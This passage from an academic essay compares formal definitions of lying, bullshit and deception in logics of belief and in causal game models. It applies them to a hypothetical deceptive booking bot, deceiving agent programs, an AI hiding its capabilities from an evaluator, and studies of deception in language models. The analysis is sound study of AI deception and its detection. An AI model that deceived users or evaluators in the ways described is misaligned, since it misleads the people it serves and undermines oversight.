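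Agents can also lie about what they know, as in a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses. Anne and Bill each hear a natural number in private, and both know that the two numbers are consecutive. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says truthfully that she doesn't know Bill's number, and Bill lies that he knows hers. If he had 1, he would know her number, because it would have to be 0 or 2, and with 0 she would have known his. So Anne concludes that Bill has 1 and announces that she knows his number, which is an honest mistake. Bill can now work out that she has 2, because with 4 she could not have believed him, so his claim to know her number would be true if he repeated it.

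### Four kinds of deception

Unlike a lie, deception requires an effect on the hearer. Sakama and colleagues sketch how to add this to BIC with an operator ⇒ for causal consequence, where φ ⇒ ψ implies that both φ and ψ are true. They get four kinds of deception:

- **By lying.** The bot lies that the flight is full, and as a result the user believes it.
- **By bluffing.** The bot says that the flight is full without having looked, intending the user to believe it, and as a result he does.
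- **By telling the truth.** The bot says that rows 1 to 30 have sold out, and as a result the user believes that the flight is full.
- **By omission.** The bot withholds the free seat from its list of available flights, and as a result the user believes that there is none.

The causal operator excludes cases in which the bot's reply did not contribute to the user's false belief. For comparison, Sakama and colleagues cite O'Neill's definition, under which a deceives h if a believes σ is false, intends h to believe σ, and h does believe it. By that definition, a bot would deceive a user who had read in the newspaper that the flight was full and had never contacted the airline.

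Deception by omission here requires the user to end up believing that there is no seat, so merely keeping the user ignorant does not count. Critics of Chisholm and Feehan's "negative" deception take the same position. *The Many Faces of Deception* (Sakama and Caminada, 2010), an earlier and fuller treatment based on Chisholm and Feehan, defines deception by commission and by omission in a logic of action and belief.

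The 2014 formulas require the speaker to believe that the induced belief is false, or at least not to believe that it is true, but they do not require it to *be* false. In the earlier example, the clerk has just sold the last seat without the bot's knowledge. If the bot lies that the flight is full and the user believes it, the formula for deception by lying is true even though the user's belief is also true. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, so the formula needs a further clause requiring σ to be false.

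The formulas also omit one way of deceiving with the truth. In *Deception*, Sarkadi points out that someone who takes the speaker for a liar will believe the opposite of what he says. A bot could truthfully tell such a user that a seat is free, intending him to conclude that the flight is full. In BIC, this counts as sincere communication, which requires only that speakers believe what they say. It is not a half-truth, because the bot does not intend the user to believe its statement.

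A deceiver can also mislead by showing something rather than saying it. In *Beyond the Spell*, Icard and Fervari (2024) analyse a magic trick in which a performer pretends to pass a coin from one hand to the other while hiding it in the first. They distinguish *simulation*, which presents something false, from *dissimulation*, which hides something true. The bot would be simulating if it coloured seat 31A as taken on its seat map, and dissimulating if it left row 31 off the map. They also distinguish what people observe from what they believe, since a user can look at a map without taking in what it shows.

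### Three grades of deceiver

None of BIC's definitions requires the speaker to know anything about the flight. We can distinguish three grades of deceiver. A *knowing* deceiver knows that the statement is false. A *believing* deceiver believes that it is false but does not know this. An *indifferent* deceiver has no view on whether it is true or false. Sakama and colleagues survey several rival definitions of lying, which differ in the grades they admit. The table covers only what each definition requires the speaker to know or believe about the statement σ, on the assumption that knowledge implies belief.

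| Definition | Condition on the speaker | Knowing | Believing | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tzouvaras: uttering a known falsehood | $K_a¬σ$ | Yes | No | No |
| Sakama and colleagues: lie | $B_a¬σ$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sakama and colleagues: bullshit | $¬B_aσ ∧ ¬B_a¬σ$ | No | No | Yes |
| Liau: "irresponsible" lie | $¬B_aσ$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baltag and Smets: lie | $¬K_aσ$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

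Both definitions that use K give strange results for programs with fallible data. A bot whose database is sometimes wrong never has information-based knowledge about the seat. It therefore can never lie about the seat under Tzouvaras's condition or Caminada's formula. It meets Baltag and Smets's condition whenever it says anything about the seat, even if it is honest and right. Using belief avoids both results, which is a good reason to use it in a definition meant for software.

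If lying is defined in terms of the speaker's beliefs, a liar may say something true, as in the case of the clerk's sale. Icard and Fervari report that logicians call this a "subjective" lie, as opposed to an "objective" lie, which is false. Long before these logics, Augustine, whom van Ditmarsch and colleagues quote, held that a man "may say a true thing, and yet lie" if he thinks it false. A user who accuses the bot of lying therefore has to show what the bot believed. Evidence that a seat was free would be useful but isn't necessary.

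Philosophers disagree about whether someone can lie by saying something they neither believe nor disbelieve. In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) notes that Chisholm and Feehan require only that liars not believe what they say, but he takes the stricter condition, that they believe it is false, as the standard. Of the definitions he reviews, an earlier version of Sakama and colleagues' formula is the first to meet all his requirements for lying. Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, had already formalised twelve definitions from the philosophical literature, so a single agreed formula is unlikely.

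The choice matters in practice because Sakama and colleagues also propose maxims for dishonest agents, under which an agent should prefer a half-truth to withholding, withholding to bullshit, and bullshit to a lie, provided each would achieve its objective. They argue that a liar deliberately implants a belief he thinks is wrong, while a bullshitter does not know whether it is wrong. But a program could exploit this ranking. A bot that wants to turn a user away could skip the database lookup so that its reply counts as bullshit rather than a lie. The user would be no better off, and a bot that skips the lookup to avoid forming a view hardly seems less culpable than one that looks and lies.

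### Programs with stored beliefs and intentions

Some researchers have built programs that deceive by reasoning about beliefs. Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* gives methods a logic program can use to work out what to lie about, bullshit about or withhold. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver called Donald and an interrogator called Ivan, both built in Jason, a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals.

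Let ψ be "the flight is full" and χ be "I have to fly tomorrow" (the researchers leave the sentences abstract). Donald starts out believing that both are false. It wants Ivan to believe χ, and it believes that Ivan accepts "if ψ, then χ". When Ivan asks whether ψ is true, Donald simulates the effect of each possible answer. If it says that ψ is false, Ivan will not infer χ. If it says that ψ is true, Ivan will believe ψ and infer χ, as Donald wants.

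Donald then estimates its chance of success by multiplying three numbers: how much Ivan trusts it, how skilled it is at communicating, and how confident it is in its model of Ivan. In the example these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives about 0.26. A "cautious" Donald lies only if the estimate is at least 0.75, so here it tells the truth. But this Ivan is "sceptical" and accepts an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75. He concludes that the opposite of what Donald said is true, and comes to believe both ψ and χ. A "reckless" Donald, whose threshold is 0.25, would have lied, and Ivan would not have reached the false conclusion.

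Sarkadi and colleagues call the cautious Donald's success "unintended deception", although their own definition of deception requires an intention. A better description is that Donald misled Ivan by accident. The case shows that distrust does not protect a hearer from false beliefs if he simply believes the opposite of whatever he is told.

We can tell what the program Donald believes by reading the list of beliefs its designers wrote for it. Sarkadi defends this approach by arguing that behaviour alone reveals little about hidden intentions. Someone who hates tea but drinks it every day in front of a friend gives the friend good evidence that he likes it. The friend could find out the truth only by learning what the tea drinker intends.

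But a list headed "beliefs" contains beliefs only if the program uses its entries in the right way. Counting those entries as beliefs gives a definition for one machine of known structure, which McCarthy thought easy to write and of little general interest. Donald does well by McCarthy's wider criteria, since it draws conclusions, pursues a goal and has beliefs about Ivan's beliefs. However, the rule that produces Donald's deceptive answer checks what Ivan believes, what Ivan would infer and how likely the attempt is to succeed, but not whether Donald believes the answer. If we deleted Donald's belief that ψ is false, the rule would produce the same words, and BIC would classify them as bullshit instead of a lie.

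The deleted belief would still have affected Donald's truthful answers, because Donald consults its beliefs when it gives up on deception. This resembles the test in which staff ask the booking bot to book the seat. Although the belief that ψ is false played no part in choosing the lie, the evidence that Donald holds it comes from how Donald behaves when it has no reason to hide it.

Donald and Ivan exchange one question and one answer, and their designers fixed all the numbers in advance. Sarkadi (2024) writes in *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence* that no computational theory yet fully explains the role of deception in societies where people and machines interact.

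### Unlimited inference and perfect self-knowledge

BIC inherits logical omniscience from its possible-worlds semantics, as Sakama and colleagues acknowledge. An agent in BIC therefore believes everything its beliefs imply, and this can make the logic classify bullshit as lying. The bot described earlier holds an encrypted passenger list and the public key but cannot read the list. If it tells a caller that Maria Lopez is not on the flight, intending to be believed, we would call this bullshit, because the bot has no idea whether she is. But if its beliefs include the file, the key and the rules of the cipher, they imply that she is on the flight, so in BIC the bot believes that she is and its reply is a lie.

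Every agent in BIC believes every theorem, so Sakama and colleagues can prove that no agent is an indifferent deceiver, or bullshitter, about one. BIC therefore counts a program as sincere when it confidently asserts a complicated logical formula that it has never checked but that happens to be a theorem, even though this would seem to be a clear case of bullshit.

Sakama and colleagues also prove that in BIC every liar believes it is lying. A lie consists of a message, a belief and an intention, and under the axioms, an agent that has any of these believes that it does. It is therefore contradictory in BIC to say that a program lied without realising it. Similar theorems hold for bullshit, withholding and half-truths.

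The design of an ordinary program does not guarantee this. In the three-part version of the bot, no single part has the information that the reply is false. If we treat the three parts as one agent that believes a seat is free and intends to mislead, under BIC we must also say that it believes it is lying. Researchers who study language models test for this kind of self-knowledge instead of assuming it.

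A related theorem concerns messages to oneself, such as notes and diary entries. Sakama and colleagues call an agent "rationally balanced" about a sentence if, when it believes the sentence, it does not intend to stop believing it. Such an agent cannot lie to itself. An AI agent that records a free seat in its log but writes "full" in the summary it will read later appears to lie to itself. BIC cannot represent the delay between writing and reading, so we would have to treat the writer and the later reader as two agents.

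### Is the bot on the list of agents?

Every model in BIC has a list of agents and a belief relation for each one. The logic has no rule for what belongs on the list. Suppose we list the version of the bot that prints "full" as a fixed text and has no information about seats, and we treat it as an agent that considers both $w_1$ and $w_2$ possible. It then communicates that the flight is full while believing neither this nor its negation, so it is bullshitting. A painted sign that reads "FULL" would be bullshitting too if we listed it in the same way. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose account of bullshit Sakama and colleagues follow, had in mind speakers who are indifferent to the truth. The formula requires only the absence of a belief, so it applies to a sign as well as to an indifferent speaker.

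Singh, Lodaya and Khemani (2022), in *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, let the list of agents change, and let agents disagree about who is on it. In their logic, an agent exists at a world if it has at least one link from that world. Their main example is a children's story, *The Gruffalo*, in which a mouse frightens a fox by inventing a monster that eats foxes. After the mouse's announcement, the gruffalo has links in the worlds the fox considers possible but none in those the mouse considers possible. The fox believes that there is such an agent and ascribes beliefs to it, while the mouse believes there is no such agent. (The mouse later meets a real gruffalo, so it had told a subjective lie.)

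An airline could do something similar by giving its fixed-text bot a name and having it say "I've just checked for you". The user would come to believe that an agent has looked for a seat and thinks there is none, though the engineers don't believe such an agent exists. The airline would then have deceived the user about both the bot and the seat.

Singh and colleagues also ask where a newly added agent's beliefs come from. In their model, a new warden arriving at a dormitory starts with the beliefs that the residents and the guard already have in common, so she does not inherit a belief that the guard holds but the residents do not. This is a reasonable convention for someone who has just read the group's web page, but the modeller still chooses it, much as Donald's designers chose what Donald would believe.

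The definition of lying has a gap once we allow for missing agents. At a world where the bot is not an agent, it has no links, so $B_b p$ and $B_b ¬p$ are both true. The bot would then meet the belief condition for lying by having no beliefs. To prevent this, we have to add that the bot has at least one link, or equivalently that it does not believe a contradiction. Axiom D already requires this of everything on BIC's list, so BIC cannot express the suspicion that the bot is not an agent. Singh and colleagues' logic can, but whoever draws the model still has to decide whether the bot gets a link in the actual world.

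## Can deception be defined by behaviour alone?

In BIC, whoever draws the model decides what a program believes. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, instead define belief, intention and deception by how an agent would act if its circumstances were different. They can then call an AI system deceptive without ascribing to it a theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others think. They focus mainly on agents that learn their behaviour through training, which have no written list of beliefs like the one Donald's designers produced. They start from Carson's definition of deception, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the induced belief is true.

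### Games drawn as diagrams

A structural causal game is a diagram of a game in which arrows connect three kinds of variables: chance variables, which no agent controls, the agents' decisions, and their utilities, which the agents try to maximise. A solid arrow means that one variable affects another. A dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent sees the variable at the start of the arrow before deciding. The diagram comes with probabilities for everything except the decisions. Each agent's policy, a rule for what to do after each thing it might observe, gives the probabilities for its decisions.

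In a diagram of the booking example, whether a seat is free is a chance variable. A dotted arrow runs from it to the bot's reply, because the bot reads the database, and another runs from the reply to the user's decision to book elsewhere or keep trying. To find out what the user would do if he could read the database himself, we add a dotted arrow from the seat to his decision and work out his best policy again. Ward and colleagues' definitions all rely on changes of this kind:

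- An agent *believes* φ if it acts as though it knew that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it known that φ is false.
- An agent *intends* to influence a variable if this was its reason for the decision it made, so that it would have decided differently had the effect already been achieved. It intends to bring about the best possible outcome of that variable.
- S *deceives* T about φ if S intends to bring about T's decision, T believes φ although φ is false, and S does not believe φ.

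This is the functional notion of belief. Philosophers call acting as though one knew something "acceptance", and many distinguish it from belief. A user might suspect that the flight still has seats but book elsewhere because they think arguing with a bot is a waste of time. That user accepts that the flight is full without believing it. Ward and colleagues treat the two as the same, arguing that acceptance is what matters between agents that want to influence each other's behaviour.

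The deceiver must intend the target's *decision* but need not have any view of the target's mind. This settles a case for which BIC had no term, in which a bot sends the word "full" only to make the user go away. If the user leaves because he accepts that the flight is full, the bot has deceived him.

### The war game

Ward and colleagues' main example has two agents, a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It sees its own type, then defends or retreats. The target sees this move, but not the type, and decides whether to attack.

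The signaller gains 2 if the target does not attack. It also gains 1 for making the move its type prefers, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. The target gains 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the target attacks only if the signaller retreats.

| Signaller's type | Move | Target's response | Signaller gains | Target gains |
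|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Defends | Does not attack | 3 | 1 |
| Strong | Retreats | Attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Weak | Defends | Does not attack | 2 | 0 |
| Weak | Retreats | Attacks | 1 | 1 |

A weak signaller gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends, as a strong signaller does. The target therefore learns nothing from seeing the signaller defend, and the probability that the signaller is strong remains 0.9. On average, the target gets 0.9 by holding back and would get 0.1 by attacking. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

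Now suppose the signaller is weak. The target would attack if it could see this, but not if it saw that the signaller was strong. In the actual game, the target never attacks. It therefore acts as though it knew the signaller was strong, and would have acted differently had it known the signaller was weak. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The signaller also has the required intention. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 instead of 2, so it defends in order to prevent an attack. The signaller does not believe it is strong. To believe this, it would have to act differently if it knew it was weak, but it defends either way. The signaller therefore meets all the conditions for deception.

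### Knowing without believing

By the same reasoning, the signaller does not believe that it is *weak*, since it would also defend if it were strong. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) say this explicitly when they use the war game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The definition of deception instead requires that the signaller not believe it is *strong*, which is also true, so functionally the signaller has no belief about its own type.

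Yet the signaller has observed its type. Its local state differs when it is weak, so by the information-based definition it *knows* that it is weak. The weak signaller is therefore a knowing deceiver by that definition, but an indifferent one by the functional definition, because it has no belief about whether it is weak. If we used both definitions in one logic, we would have to give up the principle that knowledge implies belief.

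One response is to stop requiring that a deceiver know or believe the truth. Carson's definition already doesn't require this, and the target loses just as much whether or not the deceiver meets the requirement. The signaller's best move is the same whatever its type, so it doesn't need to use what it has observed. Many effective deceivers may be like this. For example, a booking bot that is supposed to turn everyone away doesn't need the seat count.

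But the signaller counts as having no belief only because it makes so few decisions. Suppose it could also send secretly for reinforcements, which are worth sending for only if it is weak. It would send for them when weak and not when strong, so when weak it would count as believing that it is weak, although it has observed nothing new. Similarly, the denying bot's replies to users never depend on the seat, but its replies to staff may. Functional belief is relative to the decisions we include in the model, much as information-based knowledge is relative to the runs we include. McCarthy preferred structural definitions of belief to behavioural ones because a goal can keep a belief from showing in behaviour, as it does here.

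The test for intention shows that the signaller uses its information. If the target never attacked, the signaller would defend when strong and retreat when weak, which requires seeing its type. A blind signaller, which cannot see its type, also always defends. If the target never attacked, the blind signaller would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 by always defending and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 by always retreating, so it would still defend. Preventing an attack is therefore not its reason for defending, and it does not deceive the target. In the war game, then, only a signaller with access to the truth is a deceiver.

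This is not so in every game. If both types preferred to retreat, a blind signaller's only reason to defend would be to prevent an attack, and it would deceive the target whenever it happened to be weak. So deception as Ward and colleagues define it does not always require information about the truth, which seems right for bluffing. It seems wrong, however, to conclude that the sighted signaller has no belief about its type, because one decision is too little behaviour to infer a belief from, especially when the agent has a reason to hide it.

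It is also unclear whether the target is deceived. It puts the probability that the signaller is strong at 0.9 both before and after seeing the move, and this estimate is correct. It knows that one signaller in ten is bluffing and accepts the risk. The weak signaller's bluff keeps the target from finding out the truth, which it would have learned if weak signallers honestly retreated, but does not give it a new belief. Whether this is deception or only concealment depends on whether the target counts as having a false belief when it acts on a correct probability and the signaller turns out to be weak.

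### Accident and honest error

Ward and colleagues give two further examples that test whether the definition excludes cases in which nobody deceives anyone. In the first, a submarine honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise corrupts the message and the receiver gets the wrong position. The sender intends to influence where the receiver goes, but not to cause its false belief, so this is not deception. The same would be true of a booking bot that replied "not full" if the user's phone displayed only "full".

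In the second example, a tennis umpire whose observations are 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intends the player to accept the call, and the player ends up with a false belief. But the umpire also believes the ball was in, and would have called it out after a different observation, so this is an honest mistake. The booking bot with a stale database makes the same kind of mistake.

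The umpire is the reverse of the weak signaller. Like a bot with a fallible database, the umpire has a functional belief about where the ball landed but no information-based knowledge of it.

| Agent | Information-based knowledge | Functional belief | Deceives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signaller | Knows that it is weak | None about its type | Yes |
| Submarine with a noisy line | Knows where the minefield is | Has a true belief about where it is | No, because it does not intend the error |
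| Mistaken umpire | Does not know whether the ball was in | Believes that it was in | No, because the umpire believes the call |

Neither notion implies the other. Only functional belief can be mistaken, so it is the one needed to exclude honest error.

### When is an effect the reason for an act?

The definition depends heavily on intention, and the 2023 version of intention has a fault. It includes a rule from earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner that an agent intends the *best* possible outcome of a variable it influences. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) show in *The Reasons that Agents Act* where this rule fails. Suppose a program that recommends videos gains whenever the user keeps watching, and gains most if he falls asleep with the app running. The program cannot make him fall asleep. Yet under the rule, it intends his watching only in the case where he falls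 asleep, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations cause.

Their replacement compares the agent's action with an alternative. An agent intends an outcome if the alternative would be at least as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed to follow from it too. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it. The full definition also covers agents with several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, and distinguishes what an agent intends in one situation from what it intends in another.

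This definition refers to the agent's own model of the world, which an observer usually cannot inspect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* so adds a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the observer makes that outcome certain. The two versions can differ, but they provably agree for an agent that always does what is best for it, however its environment changes, and that changes its policy only when that makes it strictly better off.

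Researchers can apply the behavioural version to trained programs. In the video game CoinRun, one program learned to play on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and still ran to the end of the level. Making the coin easy to get did not change the program's policy, so getting the coin could not alone have been its reason for running right.

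The results are harder to interpret for language models, because the observer usually makes an outcome "certain" by adding a sentence to the prompt. In one example, GPT-4 translated a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence, which named the explosive, may instead have revealed what the text was about or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, if a user tells a booking bot "I've already booked with someone else" and the bot then admits that a seat is free, it may have been trying to get rid of him earlier, or it may now be treating his question as one about the airline's records.

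### Training agents not to deceive

Since the definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check another program for deception during training. Sahbane and colleagues tried this in two small games, training only the signaller and keeping the target's policy fixed.

Researchers have compared two safeguards against deception. *Path-specific objectives* remove the causal link from the signaller's move to the target's decision during training, so the signaller learns as if it could not influence the target. *Shielding* leaves the link in place. The signaller starts with a policy known to be safe, and the training program looks for a more rewarding one. Before adopting a new policy, the program checks every possible situation for deception about a chosen proposition, and rejects the policy if it finds any.

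In the war game, the signaller learned to deceive when it had no safeguard. With either safeguard, it learned the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. Against a target that attacks only when the signaller retreats, the honest policy earns an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, only slightly less than the 2.9 for always defending.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and reports a number to the target, which then bets on the value of X. The signaller normally gains when the target bets correctly. One time in ten, however, it gains more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). The signaller therefore has an incentive to report X honestly most of the time and to report the next number on those rare occasions. The target still does best to follow the reports, which are right nine times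 out of ten.

Shielding again led to the best honest policy. With path-specific objectives, the signaller learned nothing, because it could gain only by influencing the target. This safeguard removes honest advice as well as deception.

The betting game also leads to a different conclusion about what the deceiver believes. Suppose that X is 0 on one of the rare occasions, so the signaller reports 1. It would have reported 2 if X had been 1, and 0 if X had been 2. Its report therefore depends on X, and by the functional definition it *believes* that X is 0 while reporting 1. Unlike the war game's signaller, which tells everyone the same thing, this one has to use the truth to construct each false report. So a deceiver identified by the behavioural definition can have a belief contrary to its report, provided that the false report varies with the facts. A booking bot that chooses which full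 rows to mention based on where the free seat is would be such a deceiver, even if it made no other decisions.

Sahbane and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. Each game has a single round and an obvious best policy. Checking every situation would probably be impossible in a realistic setting, and shielding needs a safe policy to start from.

### Hidden beliefs and degrees of belief

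Ward and colleagues name two limits of their approach. The first is that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions. They developed the definition in a fuller paper with Tom Everitt later in 2023. According to Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, under that version an agent's belief about φ cannot be identified from its behaviour if the agent does not respond to φ. This describes the weak signaller more cautiously, because it leaves open that the signaller has a belief its one move cannot show.

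The second limit is that functional belief has no degrees. In the war game, the target holds back when the signaller is strong with probability 0.9, but it would also hold back at 0.51 and would count as believing the same thing. What it counts as believing also depends on the stakes. Suppose the signaller still always defends, but the target now gains 10 for attacking a weak signaller. Attacking is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average and holding back is worth 0.9, so the target attacks. It acts as though it knew the signaller was weak, and would act differently if it knew otherwise. By the definition, it therefore believes that the signaller is weak, even though it gives this a probability of 0.1. "Acceptance" is a better word than "belief" for such a state.

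Another difficulty is that these diagrams assume that all the agents understand the game correctly and in the same way. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe a case where they don't. A human evaluator can see how capable an AI system is, and will deploy it only if it reports its capabilities truthfully. The system wrongly thinks that the evaluator cannot see its capabilities and is looking for dangerous ones, so it hides its capabilities if they are high. The evaluator then rejects it for being dishonest. The system's attempt to deceive fails because it was wrong about what the evaluator knew.

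To represent this, Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent probabilities for the different games it might be playing, including what the other agents believe in each. Their model can therefore express both degrees of belief and beliefs about beliefs. But as in BIC, the modeller specifies the agents' beliefs rather than inferring them from behaviour.

### Who uses the definition, and who disputes it?

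Starace and colleagues propose four levels of safeguards for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A project falls under the scheme only if its system meets Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. Starace and colleagues chose this definition because researchers can test it by changing a system's inputs, and because it covers deception by true statements. It also lets them separate deception from persuasion, in which the persuader acts as though the claim it promotes is true.

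However, their wording for algorithms changes the definition by adding that a deceptive algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". The weak signaller fails this requirement because it would also defend if it were strong. So does a bot that replies "full" whatever its database lists. The requirement would count the deceiver in the betting game as deceptive but exclude the one in the war game, the original definition's main example. Read literally, it would leave some of the simplest deceivers without safeguards.

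Other researchers focus on behaviour and leave out intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites Ward and colleagues for its working definition of deception as misrepresenting the truth in a way that can affect what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The definition omits intent and every other attitude of the deceiver because researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions. The paper therefore has to exclude honest mistakes separately, by distinguishing deception from hallucination, the term for a model's factual errors.

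*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also sets intention aside. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief, acts reasonably on it, and thereby actually or potentially benefits the signaller, and if the receiver's belief conflicts with the signaller's. The definition therefore requires the deceiver to have a belief, although the survey presents it as independent of mental states. The weak signaller doesn't meet this requirement if "belief" is read functionally, but does if it is read as information-based knowledge.

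The choice of definition also affects how much deception researchers report. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), language models play a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. One room carries a points penalty, and only one agent knows which. Casey and colleagues count the informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares this information nor uses it to help the others. By this definition, eight models behaved deceptively in 73% of the games, with individual rates from 6% to 100%. They call Ward and colleagues' definition narrower because it requires a false belief. In 69% of its games, the model Grok 4.6 stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the penalty room. Where it merely stayed silent and the others remained uncertain, it withheld information but did not deceive anyone in the narrower sense. Casey and colleagues report each kind of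 behaviour separately, so readers can apply a stricter definition.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects to inferring deceit from outputs alone. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but nothing in the system selects the denial for its effect on anyone. This is a good objection to definitions based only on what a system says and does. It has less force against Ward and colleagues, because the coins would land the same way however the recipient was going to react, so the system fails their test for intention. Shkolnikov proposes a similar test, which checks whether a model prefers a false report only when it gains from misleading someone. But he still requires knowledge, defining deceit as misrepresenting information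 "known by the system" with the intent to mislead.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want a stricter standard for a different reason, because they are interested in *strategic* deception, in which an agent acts because of how the action will affect another's state of mind. A poker player who bluffs meets this standard, since the player considers what the opponent will think. A stick insect that misleads birds by its shape does not, and neither does an opossum that plays dead by instinct. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it let out to play also falls short if it doesn't consider what its owner thinks.

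The dog shows how this differs from Ward and colleagues' definition. The dog would not whine if the door were going to open anyway, so it intends its owner's decision to open it. The owner falsely believes the dog needs to go out. The dog whines whether it needs to or not, so it has no functional belief that it does. By the behavioural definition it deceives its owner, but for Smith and colleagues it may only be repeating a trick that worked. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that is some evidence of a learned response.

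Smith and colleagues also take a functional view of belief, close to Dennett's, but they doubt that behaviour always settles which beliefs and goals an agent has. If we know what an agent wants and what it does, we can often work out what it believes. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and in the war game the payoffs are given. With a language model, we may know neither its goals nor its beliefs, and in a plain conversation its only actions are its statements, so there may be no other behaviour to check them against.

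## Do language models have beliefs that could contradict what they say?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each token's list separately. The model then uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

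*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how developers train a language model in two stages. They first adjust its weights, the numbers that govern its computations, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next in a huge collection of text. They then adjust the weights again so that it produces answers people rate highly.

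Suppose the booking bot runs on a language model. The deceiving program Donald had a list of beliefs written by its designers. The bot's developers instead specified a training procedure, which produced billions of numbers, with no part labelled as beliefs. The prompt doesn't settle what the bot believes either, because the model could ignore a sentence such as "Flight 12 has a free seat", treat it as part of a story, or take it for a customer's mistake.

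Some systems built around a language model keep a written file of observations and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that these "language agents" have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical theories, partly because their designers meant the sentences in the file to work as beliefs and desires do in everyday psychology. But whether a sentence works as a belief depends on how the network uses it, so we still need to ask whether the network's own states count as beliefs.

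### Arguments that a text predictor has no beliefs

The linguists Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, argue that ChatGPT cannot lie:

1. To assert something sincerely, a speaker must judge that it is true.
2. This judgement draws on evidence about the world and on the speaker's own preferences and private beliefs.
3. ChatGPT has neither. It has a great deal of text, but no way to compare the text with reality.
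4. It therefore cannot judge anything to be true, and has no beliefs, not even false ones.
5. A liar has to know the truth and decide to depart from it, so ChatGPT cannot lie.

They accept that ChatGPT can mislead people, for instance when its data are incomplete, but not that it can do so intentionally.

The third step is much more plausible for a bare chatbot than for a booking bot that queries a database and gets a different result once the seat has been sold. Murray Shanahan, who had earlier urged caution about the word "belief", makes a similar distinction in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He argues that we cannot ask a simple chatbot whether the pot is full of water, because it does not inhabit our world. The need for caution lessens, he thinks, as developers let a model take in images, retrieve web pages and run code.

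The second step matters less than it seems to. Giannakidou and Mari themselves say that a speaker's preferences play no role in plain factual cases, such as whether someone has read *War and Peace*. Whether flight 12 has a free seat is also a plain factual question, so a lack of preferences would not stop the bot from judging it.

In *ChatGPT Is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that because developers build language models to produce convincing text, the models are indifferent to whether that text is true. They conclude that the models' outputs are bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, even when they happen to be true.

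Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this kind of argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success rather than true beliefs, but we track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could similarly help a model predict text. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) agrees that beliefs could arise as a by-product of training. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply shows that a text predictor could have beliefs, but we need other evidence to show that any particular one does.

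The charge of bullshit also conflates indifference to the truth with lack of belief. A model might represent that a seat is free and be indifferent to whether its reply matches. It would be bullshitting by Frankfurt's standard, but not by the logical definition, because it would have a belief about the seat. If it also intended the user to believe the reply, it would be lying.

Some philosophers deny that chatbots make assertions. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) discusses the view that a chatbot's output is only a "quasi-assertion", which users treat as an assertion in a kind of make-believe. If so, the bot neither lies nor bullshits, whatever it believes. It could still deceive, since deception does not require an assertion.

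### Arguments from representation and prediction

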